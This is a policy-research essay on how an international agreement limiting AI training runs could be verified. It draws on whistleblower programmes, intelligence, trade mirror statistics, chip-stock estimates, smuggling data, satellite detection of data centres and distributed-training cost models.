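Researchers have compiled several lists of ways to check compliance with AI agreements. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whose consent they need:

- *National technical means* need no permission from the country under suspicion. They are satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- *Access-dependent methods* are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
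- *Hardware-dependent methods* need rules about how companies make chips. They are chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses.

Nine of the ten methods are mainly patrols, and whistleblowing is the only clear alarm. Financial intelligence comes close to being an alarm because it relies on banks to report suspicious payments.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent "layers" of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They rate the human layers as closest to ready. The hardware layers still have unsolved technical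 problems, and a cheater could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues mean each layer to help with hidden sites as well as declared ones. But inspectors can attach a sensor only to a computer they have found, so the early stages of a search would probably depend mostly on the human layers, which are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering. These three layers look less independent than the other three, because a government that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely makes whistleblowing less likely, prepares its staff for interviews and gives foreign spies fewer people to recruit.

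*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) has the longest list, with 28 mechanisms, though it concerns limits on AI research rather than on training runs. Eight of the mechanisms are for covert projects, twelve for organizations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The eight for covert projects all work through people, using methods such as interviews, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations, and none needs special hardware. Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first among them.

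Some of Scher's pessimism about detection does not apply to large training runs. About half of the research advances behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Scher considers that too small for anyone to detect reliably. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is 10,000 times larger and needs many more chips, suppliers and probably staff.

All three catalogues recommend whistleblowers and interviews, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. Wasil and colleagues, for example, credit Baker with suggesting regular interviews, and the later papers draw on much of the same literature. No government has yet tried any of these methods on a secret training run.

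### Employees

An employee can know more than any outside source about what the developer trained, for how long, on which chips, and what it told the regulator. But employees have strong reasons to stay silent. An informant may lose a job and a large shareholding, be sued for breach of confidence or, if a government runs the project, go to prison. Many employees will also believe in the project.

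The usual model for overcoming this is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The programme pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Scher puts its payments since 2010 at more than $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues recount that in 2016 three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the informants received a fifth of that, $83 million.

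Such a programme could work against a company. If the maximum fine were 3% of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, a developer with sales of $10 billion would owe up to $300 million, and an informant would receive $30–90 million of that at the American percentages. A foreign government that had broken an agreement would probably pay no fine, so the reward would need another source. Scher suggests that countries also offer asylum to the informant's family. An informant can report a violation only if a rule has been broken, and several current laws do not require a developer to declare a model that it never releases.

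The size of the team matters a great deal. If *n* people know about a run and each has an independent probability *p* of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that each person's chance of reporting, *p*, is only 0.5%. If 1,000 people know the secret, the chance of at least one report is over 99%, but with 50 people it is about 22%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because a careful operator will choose people who share its aims, so the true chance for a small team may be lower still. Wasil and colleagues list small organizations and strict secrecy as the natural ways to evade this method.

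Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. Inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring those systems than to monitoring people. However, AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, and a project that uses them could need fewer people who might disclose it.

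Interviews can help when an operator blocks its staff from contacting a monitor. If inspectors interview everybody, employees can speak without having to draw attention to themselves by requesting a meeting. This protects them less if their own government observes the interviews, which Scher mentions as a possible safeguard against misconduct by inspectors.

Another of Scher's mechanisms would strengthen the nil declaration. At regular intervals, five or more employees from different divisions would each sign a statement that the organization was doing no forbidden research. If the statement covered undeclared training runs, an operator hiding one would have to either tell more people about it or have them sign a statement they could later discover to be false.

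### Suppliers and rival developers

Chip sellers know how many chips a customer bought and where they first went. They usually do not know what the customer does with them, and a reseller or shell company may hide who the customer is. A seller that asks awkward questions risks losing a large order to a competitor. (What its records can show about the location of chips is a separate problem.)

Cloud companies are better placed to find undeclared training runs, because they can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how heavily it uses them. Ten thousand chips running together for a month would stand out, though the company might not be able to tell that they were being used for training. It may also be reluctant to report a customer, because it has promised its customers confidentiality, earns money from every hour of use and may be training large models of its own on the same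 machines.

Builders and electricity suppliers know a site's size and the power it can draw, often years before it starts running. But a data centre for training can look much like one for inference, and a run in an existing building may need no new construction. Contractors also have reasons not to report what they know, because they sign confidentiality agreements and want to be hired again.

Banks are in much the same position when a customer launders money. They are not the victims, and they earn fees from the transactions. American law nevertheless requires them to report suspicious transactions. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme. Investigators made several arrests and seized more than $100 million.

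Wasil and colleagues suggest that financial institutions should similarly flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Cloud companies and chip sellers could have the same duty, with a penalty for those that fail to report. Honest companies would then have less reason to fear losing business to competitors that ignore suspicious purchases. Sting operations, which Scher also lists, would test the dishonest companies. An agent could pose as a customer who wants to rent chips for a forbidden project and see whether the owner agrees.

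Rival developers are the closest equivalent to the injured exporter. They have a strong motive to complain, and they know what a large run requires. A rival might notice that another laboratory had hired specialists in very large runs, bought more chips than its products seemed to need, or made an unexplained jump in its models' ability. These are only clues, since better algorithms, for example, could produce the same jump. A rival may also exaggerate to bring inspectors into a competitor's offices, or keep quiet because it has an undeclared run of its own.

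A monitor should therefore treat a rival's report as a reason to look and not as evidence of a violation.

### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments and recruit people inside a project. They are also the only one of these sources that routinely looks for what a foreign government wants to hide. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to use its own technical means of verification and prohibited the other from interfering with them. An AI agreement could include the same terms.

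Intelligence agencies may stay silent about what they find because revealing it could expose how they learned it, or because their own government would rather copy the foreign project or keep the information for later bargaining. If they do speak, other countries may not believe them, because they can seldom publish evidence such as a recording of an intercepted telephone call. By contrast, the United States could name the Chinese and Indian programmes it counter-notified, and anyone could ask those governments about them. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in verifying intelligence as one of its main disadvantages.

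Intelligence can also be wrong. Scher cites a 2004 British inquiry for its account of methods for finding secret weapons programmes. The government set up that inquiry after inspectors in Iraq failed to find the weapons that British and American intelligence had reported. An AI monitor that relied on one agency's word could similarly mistake a data centre that was only running a chatbot for one carrying out an undeclared training run.

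### When to ask the operator

A monitor of training runs could copy much of the WTO's yearly cycle, though this is our own suggestion. It would write to the owners of large numbers of chips and search planning applications, company announcements and job advertisements. It would then ask each owner to confirm what it had found. If an owner did not confirm a well-supported entry, the monitor would still publish it, marked as unconfirmed.

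Sending an entry back for comment is riskier with training runs than with trade measures. A trade regulation stays in force while the government considers its reply, so the Secretariat loses nothing by asking. An operator asked about a suspected training run can pause it, delete the logs, and continue from a saved copy of the model at another site. The monitor should therefore collect records that the operator does not control, such as the cloud company's invoices or the electricity supplier's readings, before asking for an explanation.

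Some cases will need an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand one at short notice at any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right. Governments may be equally reluctant to demand entry to a data centre because of a tip, so the monitor will need records that are convincing without an inspection.

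## Can trade statistics reveal a barrier that nobody has admitted?

Customs offices produce records of this kind every day, and economists have used them to find hidden behaviour without inspecting a building or questioning a witness. They compare two countries' records of the same shipments, estimate how much trade is missing, or look for suspicious patterns in how officials enforce a rule.

### Two records of the same shipment

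When goods cross a border, one customs office records them leaving and another records them arriving. Economists call a comparison of the two "mirror statistics". An importer who lies to pay less tax usually lies only to the second office, so the two records do not match.

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this method on Hong Kong's exports to China in 1998. For each product they calculated:

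evasion gap = log(value of exports Hong Kong recorded) − log(value of imports China recorded)

A gap of zero means that the records agree, and a gap of 0.03 means that they differ by about 3%. Fisman and Wei then tested whether the gap grew with the Chinese tax on the product, counting both the tariff and value-added tax:

evasion gap = constant + *b* × tax rate + error

If importers cheat more when they can save more, *b* should be above zero. Across 1,663 products, it was 2.93, with a standard error (the likely size of a chance error in the estimate) of 0.74, so each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger. The average tax was already 36%, and Fisman and Wei calculated that raising it further would have reduced China's revenue because importers would have hidden so much more.

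The average gap was misleading on its own. It was slightly negative, meaning China typically recorded more goods arriving from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded sending. Hong Kong re-exported over five times as many foreign goods to China as it exported of its own, and Chinese customs seem to have counted some of the foreign goods as Hong Kong products. Fisman and Wei argued that this error should not vary with the tax, because China charged the same rate whichever origin it recorded. The error therefore distorted the average gap but not the link between the gap and the tax.

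Their other results also suggest that tax was the motive. China exempted many imports from tariffs, and among fully exempt products the gap did not grow with the tax rate. When China cut its tariffs in October 1997, the gap tended to shrink most for the products with the largest cuts.

### A false label or a false price

An importer can lie about what the goods are, what they cost or how many there are. In this invented example, an importer buys two kinds of desk:

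| | Exporting country's record | Importing country's record |
|---|---|---|
| Steel desks (40% tax) | 1,000 at $100 = $100,000 | 700 at $80 = $56,000 |
| Wooden desks (20% tax) | 1,000 at $100 = $100,000 | 1,300 at $100 = $130,000 |

Both countries recorded 2,000 desks, so nobody smuggled any. But the importer declared 300 steel desks as wooden ones and understated the price of the other 700, which cut the tax bill from $60,000 to $48,400. The evasion gap for steel desks is 0.58, of which 0.36 comes from the false labels and 0.22 from the false price. For wooden desks the gap is −0.26, because the importing country recorded more of them than the exporting country did.

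Nobody can trace every item across the thousands of products in real trade, so Fisman and Wei added the average tax on closely related products to their equation. If importers were using false labels, a product's gap should be larger when similar products were taxed less, and Fisman and Wei found this pattern.

Fisman and Wei then repeated the test with quantities instead of values. The effect of a product's own tax was 8.37 and the effect of the tax on similar products was −7.93, so the two almost cancelled out. Raising the tax on a whole group of similar products would therefore have barely changed the missing quantity, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods rather than smuggling them. For values, the two effects were 6.07 and −3.16, which leaves about 2.9 that relabelling does not explain. Understated prices probably explain the remainder, although Fisman and Wei call their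 evidence of underpricing limited.

Chinese furniture imports fit this account. In 1996, the highest and lowest taxes within a narrow category of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in the trade statistics was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items. After China made the furniture taxes uniform in 1997, that 64% difference fell to about 3%.

The method has since produced similar results elsewhere. Mengistu, Molla and Mascagni (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Missing Imports*, used records of individual transactions and found, with some qualification, that evasion rises with the tax rate.

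### Gaps without fraud

The main weakness of mirror statistics is that two countries' records can differ even when both report honestly. The World Bank's *Exploring the puzzle of trade discrepancies in international trade statistics* explains that import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, and that goods sent through a third country can be recorded with the wrong origin. In a sample of more than 40 importing countries, the average discrepancy was about 85%, mostly because importers recorded more than exporters did, whereas tariff evasion would make them record less. A monitor who treated every mismatch as fraud would have a very high false-alarm rate.

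A change in the gap between two countries' records of the same trade is usually better evidence than the gap's size. In 2018 the United States recorded $563 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $480 billion of exports to the United States. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that in 2025 China's figure exceeded the American one by a record $112 billion. The difference between the two records therefore shifted by nearly $200 billion in seven years.

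The timing suggests that American tariffs were the cause. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizing research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the old gap narrowed sharply after the United States imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and reversed in 2020.

Bloomberg estimates that up to a quarter of China's shipments in 2025 may have escaped the tariffs, but lists fraud as only one of the reasons. Some of the gap in the trade statistics may come from legal shipments. *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025) notes, for example, that goods sent directly to consumers had favourable tariff treatment. The totals cannot show how much of the gap comes from such shipments and how much from false declarations.

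Mirror statistics reveal traders deceiving a government about their goods, rather than a government disguising its motives for a trade barrier. Kee and Nicita connect the two in *Trade Fraud and Non-Tariff Measures*, where they found that the gap between two countries' records grows as non-tariff measures at the border become more restrictive. They attribute this to traders giving a false country of origin or product type to avoid the measures. According to the World Bank, the pattern appears mainly in standardized goods and in trade between rich and poor countries.

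An unusual gap could therefore alert a monitor to a licence or inspection rule that costs traders much more than the government admits. It would not show that the government intended the rule to protect domestic producers, since traders also lie to get around genuine safety rules.

### Trade that should have happened

A barrier that keeps goods out leaves no shipment for either country to record, so economists have to estimate what would have happened without the barrier, using prices or quantities.

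The price method looks for a difference between what a product costs at the border and what it sells for inside the country:

price gap = (selling price − border price − tariff − local costs) ÷ border price

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign pump costs $100 on arrival, pays a $10 tariff, costs $5 to distribute and sells for $138. The unexplained $23 is equivalent to an extra tariff of 23%. But this calculation assumes that the pumps on sale match the ones in the border statistics. If they are better, some of the $23 reflects their higher quality. The distributor may also be able to charge more because it has few competitors.

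Kee, Nicita and Olarreaga, in *Estimating Trade Restrictiveness Indices*, published in 2009, used quantities for 78 countries. Their method predicts a country's imports of each product, allowing for its tariffs, and estimates how much lower imports are where a non-tariff measure applies. It then converts the shortfall into a tariff that would have had the same effect:

tariff equivalent ≈ percentage shortfall in imports ÷ percentage fall in imports for each 1% rise in price

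In another example with invented numbers, a country would normally import 1,000 tonnes of cheese but imports 800, a shortfall of 20%. If each 1% rise in price reduces imports by 2%, the measure is equivalent to a tariff of about 10%. If each 1% rise reduces imports by 4%, the same shortfall is equivalent to a tariff of about 5%. An error in estimating how buyers respond to prices therefore directly changes the estimated tariff.

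The more serious weakness is the prediction itself. The country may import less cheese than expected because its people prefer their own, because one supermarket chain dominates the market, or because foreign dairies lack refrigerated transport. Even if a regulation is responsible, a rule against contaminated cheese can reduce imports as much as a rule meant to block competitors.

In *It's Not (Just) the Tariffs*, Taglioni and Kee (2025) show how a rule can exclude foreigners without targeting them. Exporters in poorer countries often cannot afford the tests and certificates that rich countries require, so they sell something else or sell elsewhere. If every product counts equally, India's measures are equivalent to a tariff of about 1.6% on American goods, and American measures are equivalent to about the same tariff on Indian goods. When Taglioni and Kee weight products by how much the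 two countries trade, Indian exporters face the equivalent of about 3.5% and American exporters less than 0.2%. They attribute such differences mainly to what each country sells and how well its companies can comply.

Weighting by trade can also hide the harshest barriers. Taglioni and Kee put the tariff equivalent of Paraguay's measures at 4.6% in a simple average but 0.8% when weighted by imports. A measure that stops all imports of a product has no weight in the second figure, because there are no imports to count.

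Some non-tariff measures increase trade, for instance by assuring shoppers that foreign food is safe. Kee and colleagues' original method did not allow for this. *Trade Restrictiveness Indices in Presence of Externalities*, a later paper that reanalysed their database, found a positive effect on trade for about 39% of the product lines that these measures covered. A monitor who assumed that all such measures restrict trade would have been wrong about a large share of them.

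The method starts from a list of known measures. It can show that a published licensing rule restricts trade more than the government claims, but it cannot estimate the effect of an unwritten instruction that is missing from the list. An analyst could look for trade shortfalls that no listed measure explains, but these would also reflect every other influence the model left out.

The estimates also arrive late, which is why *Measuring Global Trade Policy Activity* (Centorrino, Diakantoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the indices developed by Kee and colleagues as unsuitable for regular monitoring. Even the figures that Taglioni and Kee published in October 2025 rely on lists of measures from around 2018.

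### Refusals at the American border

Officials can also turn a legitimate rule into a barrier by enforcing it more strictly against foreigners. The duty to notify the WTO does not cover stricter enforcement of an existing standard.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the opportunity to do this. It must prove that an American product violates a standard to keep it off the market, but it can refuse an import that merely "appears" to violate one. It inspects only about 1% of the imports it regulates, which include food, medicines, cosmetics and medical devices, so its choice of what to inspect matters a great deal.

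Grundke and Moser (2016), in *Hidden Protectionism?*, matched the FDA's list of refused shipments to American import statistics for 2002 to 2014. The data cover 93 groups of products and 170 exporting countries. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(imports this year) = effect of imports in the previous two years + *b* × log(1 + refusals last year) + fixed effects + error

The fixed effects adjust for each year and for each pairing of a country with a product, so the equation compares Indian seafood, for example, with Indian seafood in other years rather than with German medicines.

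In a simple version of the equation, more refusals went with *higher* imports. The FDA pays more attention to products whose imports are growing, so the growth was causing the refusals. To correct for this, Grundke and Moser used refusals from earlier years to predict later ones, then measured the effect of the predicted part. They found that 10% more refusals reduced imports by about 1.3%. The reduction was about 2% for countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and there was no significant effect for OECD members.

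Their dollar estimate is less believable. They calculate that a rise in refusals of one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, would cost the average non-OECD country $2.8 billion a year in exports. But non-OECD countries together sold the United States about $250 billion a year of these goods. Across the 147 countries in the sample, that averages $1.7 billion each, less than the estimated loss, so the percentage effect is a safer guide.

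### Why the refusals looked protectionist

Grundke and Moser based their suspicion on several features of the refusals. Almost all of the damage to trade came from refusals made without laboratory analysis, where officers have the most discretion. The damage fell on poorer countries, which may be less able to retaliate, and was greatest from 2008 to 2012, when American unemployment averaged 8.3%, compared with 5.3% in the previous six years. Refusals of goods from non-OECD countries rose in those years even after Grundke and Moser accounted for new standards that the United States had notified to the WTO.

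American producers were also known to have lobbied against imports. Catfish farmers had pressed for more frequent inspections of imported catfish, and avocado growers had helped keep out Mexican avocados until 1997. Grundke and Moser concluded that the pattern was consistent with hidden protectionism but did not prove it. The journal version, Grundke and Moser (2019), reports the same pattern.

Several innocent explanations remain. The most plausible is the extra staff and money the FDA received from Congress after the financial crisis. The number of shipments it inspected doubled from under 140,000 in 2008 to nearly 280,000 in 2011. Unemployment, inspections, staff and budget all rose together, so Grundke and Moser could not separate their effects on refusals. Their adjustment for each year removes any change that affected all countries equally, but not the effect of sending extra inspectors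 to examine goods from countries with a poor safety record.

Grundke and Moser's measure shows that refusals of shipments from non-OECD countries rose by only about 4–6% in the crisis years. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that officers were inspecting more shipments rather than judging each one more harshly. That would not completely clear the FDA, since the catfish farmers wanted more inspections.

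A refusal without a laboratory test is not necessarily arbitrary either, since an officer can see that fish is rotten or that a certificate is missing. The FDA also issues alerts under which it automatically refuses goods from a company or country with past violations, unless the importer can show that the goods comply. Missing paperwork and such alerts probably affect poorer exporters most, whatever the state of the American job market.

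Grundke and Moser considered whether foreign goods had become worse during the crisis, and cited research that found no fall in the quality of American imports. But that research covered the trade collapse of 2008–2009, not the whole period to 2012. Goods of the same general quality can also differ in how often they break safety rules.

Some of their supporting evidence is weak. In a summary for VoxEU, they wrote that China and Russia seemed to be among the countries that lost most from refusals in the crisis years, while Ukraine lost least, and hinted at a diplomatic motive. Their working paper notes that the differences behind this ranking are not statistically significant. The main result for poorer countries also narrowly loses significance if they leave out India.

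Economists do not even agree that governments become more protectionist in recessions. Grundke and Moser cite work by Andrew Rose that found no such tendency since the Second World War, alongside other studies that found some. Overall, the refusals would justify asking the FDA how it chose its inspections, but not accusing it of protectionism. (What a trade tribunal would accept as proof is a separate legal question.)

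### When these methods work

Mirror statistics need two independent records. The Hong Kong test worked because importers in China had a reason to lie to Chinese customs, while exporters had no similar reason to lie in Hong Kong. If the exporting country also taxes the goods, the exporter may understate their value too, which shrinks or removes the gap between the two records. The price and enforcement methods have no second record of each event, so they depend much more on the analyst's assumptions.

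All of the methods need many repeated transactions. In Fisman and Wei's main test, the tax rate explained only 2% of the variation in the gap. A ten-point difference in tax moved the gap by about 0.3, but gaps typically varied by about 2 for other reasons, so one could infer almost nothing from a single product's gap about whether its importers were cheating. We roughly calculate from their standard error that they needed at least 400 products to distinguish the effect from chance. Even with enough products, such a test shows that cheating is common among heavily taxed goods, but not who cheated.

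The analyst also needs a stable model of normal behaviour. Fisman and Wei chose 1998 partly because China kept the same tariffs all year. The American refusals are harder to interpret because the financial crisis changed trade, unemployment and the FDA's budget at almost the same time, so nobody knows how many refusals would have been normal.

Finally, the test works only if the evader is not shaping the data to defeat it. Chinese importers in 1998 probably did not expect anyone to compare their declarations with Hong Kong's records product by product. Customs authorities in developing countries increasingly make such comparisons, so a careful importer has a reason to make the records match. The World Bank quotes a European Anti-Fraud Office report on professionals who sell importers a complete package, including a change of container in a transit country and new invoices and certificates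 of origin.

A government could adapt in much the same way. If FDA officials wanted to protect American producers and knew about Grundke and Moser's test, they could order a laboratory analysis before each refusal and turn away a few more European shipments. The suspicious pattern would fade, but poorer countries' exports would still be refused at the border.

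## Can hidden chips and computing sites be found from outside?

A monitor of training runs could adapt mirror statistics to hardware, by setting the chips that manufacturers have sold against the chips that owners have declared or that somebody has located:

missing chips = chips sold − chips retired − chips declared or located

Manufacturers probably report their chip sales fairly honestly, since the figures go to investors and they have little reason to understate them. But a chip count is cumulative, unlike annual customs statistics, so a mistake from 2023 stays in the total until somebody corrects it.

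### Counting the world's chips

The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that works from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Its June 2026 analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. According to its *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held, the stock passed 30 million H100-equivalents before the end of September.

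Epoch AI has also been matching chips to buildings. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the first 13 American data centres in its database held about 15% of the world's stock of chips. The known sites held 26% by the end of March 2026, and *AI data centers*, also from Epoch AI, gives an estimate of 44% across 86 sites for September.

The other 56% may not be hidden, since the share rose quickly mainly because researchers covered more sites. A regulator with legal powers could extend that coverage faster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, so reports from these five companies could cover most of it. It would be harder to account for the chips that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other", a significant minority of the world's chips that it does not assign to any of the largest owners.

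The sales estimates are uncertain too. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The estimates omit smaller manufacturers and do not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. Chips also take weeks or months to go from delivery to use. At the growth rate above, the world was adding about 1.6 million H100-equivalents a month in spring 2026, so a one-month delay would leave that much computing capacity sold but not yet running.

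### How large a gap is too large?

An H100 at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, that gives:

output of one chip = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

If 5% of an illustrative world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, the missing 500,000 chips would be enough for about 17 such runs at the same time, or about 170 runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

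Errors of this size happen without anyone cheating. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had failed to subtract them from the "Other" category. According to its *Changelog*, the mistake inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. That many chips could, in theory, carry out about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

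A trade economist could tolerate a 5% error, because random errors average out over many products. A chip monitor is looking for a single event, so it can't rely on averaging. To rule out one 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a stock of 20.2 million chips, the monitor would have to account for all but 0.14% of them.

A gap would not prove that a run had taken place either. The missing chips could be in warehouses, in scrapyards or in thousands of small companies' server rooms. A monitor learns more from a gap in a single owner's chips than from one in the world total, because an investigator can ask the owner where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 onwards, while Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Most of the missing 50,000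 seem to be recent models. Epoch AI converts them to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for four of the runs above.

### Smuggled chips

Megaspeed is under scrutiny because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A smuggled chip is counted in the manufacturer's sales but not under its real owner. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

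Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, discounts that total for doubtful allegations, then scales it up for unnoticed smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in banned chips by what each one sells, giving about 700,000.

The two are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The first also depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. Epoch AI based that guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

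The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Some of its evidence came from 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI modelled its own dealer estimate on this work, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is little extra evidence for either.

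Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for ten 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most buyers probably hold far too few chips for one such run. CNAS found that listings for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips when they gave a quantity, and listings for separate cards averaged 400.

Mirror statistics can also detect this trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The importers Fisman and Wei studied lied on arrival to save tax. Here the false record is probably the export record, because the trade breaks American rules while selling the chips inside China is legal. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through Malaysia could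 explain part of the gap.

Procurement records are better for tracing the routes that diverted chips take than for estimating how many are diverted. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of about $13.4 million. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme at the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of hardware. Investigators can get names and addresses from the records that C4ADS (2026) used, but those records evidently miss almost all of the chips.

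### What a satellite can see

Whoever acquires the chips still has to house, power and cool them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better show a data centre's main halls, rows of backup generators, electrical substation and clusters of large cooling fans. A large hall with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. A series of images shows how fast a site is growing. In case studies of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. Satellite images cannot show the chips inside the buildings.

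An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and then its number of chips from that power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images, regulatory filings and data on chip efficiency to estimate that one Nebraska site has 237 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents. A similar Epoch AI estimate puts Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

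Construction records help fill gaps in the images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI also uses land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. These records are useful because the owners of such sites mostly apply for permits and often announce their plans. Epoch AI's 44% therefore measures how well researchers find sites that nobody is trying very hard to hide.

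Infrared images add information about timing. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page for such images, claims that heat from chillers and substations shows when a data centre starts operating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that infrared sensing can find undeclared data centres. But heavy power use alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. (Metering inside declared data centres is a separate question.)

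Estimates of the smallest site a satellite can find vary. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives about 10 MW as the size above which detection is easy. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts (kW), so we can convert these limits into chips:

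| H100s at one site | Power drawn | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | about 500 years |
| 128 | 0.2 MW | about 62 years |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | about 4 years |
| 6,000 | 10 MW | about 16 months |
| 29,000 | 47 MW | 100 days |

The most efficient new chips need little more than half the power for the same work, which would bring the 100-day site down to about 27 MW. That is still above Parshall's limit but well below the sites the Federation of American Scientists studied.

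An operator who can wait needs a smaller site. How long it is worth waiting depends on how fast the field is moving, since a very long run will lose to a later one that uses better chips and methods:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip value for money + growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of spending)

At recent growth rates this comes to about 4.5 months. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that it would rise to about two years under a strict international agreement that slowed all three rates. In that time, about 3,900 H100s drawing 6 MW could reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement that slowed AI would therefore make a secret site harder to see from space.

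### One run across many sites

In an ordinary training run, all the chips exchange results at every step. This requires extremely fast connections, which is the main reason for putting the chips in one place. Newer distributed training methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, so much slower connections are enough.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Colleagues there have drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest limit that Rahman found in the literature. Rahman asked what it would cost to exceed various training thresholds in two years with every site below that limit and only a 100-megabit internet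 connection. The model has two steps:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × *η*

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × *χ*

Here *η* (eta), a number between 0 and 1, accounts for the efficiency lost by working apart. Rahman calculates it by multiplying up to four factors, which cover combining the copies only occasionally, compressing what the sites send, averaging many copies, and sometimes dividing one copy between sites. Averaging usually reduces efficiency the most. The second number, *χ* (chi), reflects the limited memory at each site. A small site cannot hold a large model, so the operator trains a small one for longer than is efficient, and the extra computation improves it less and less.

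For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman's model gives an *η* of 0.37 and a *χ* of 0.625. The operator performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match 10²⁵ in a single data centre, and the resulting AI model is no better than one from an efficient run of 6.4 × 10²⁴.

| Threshold exceeded | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
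| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
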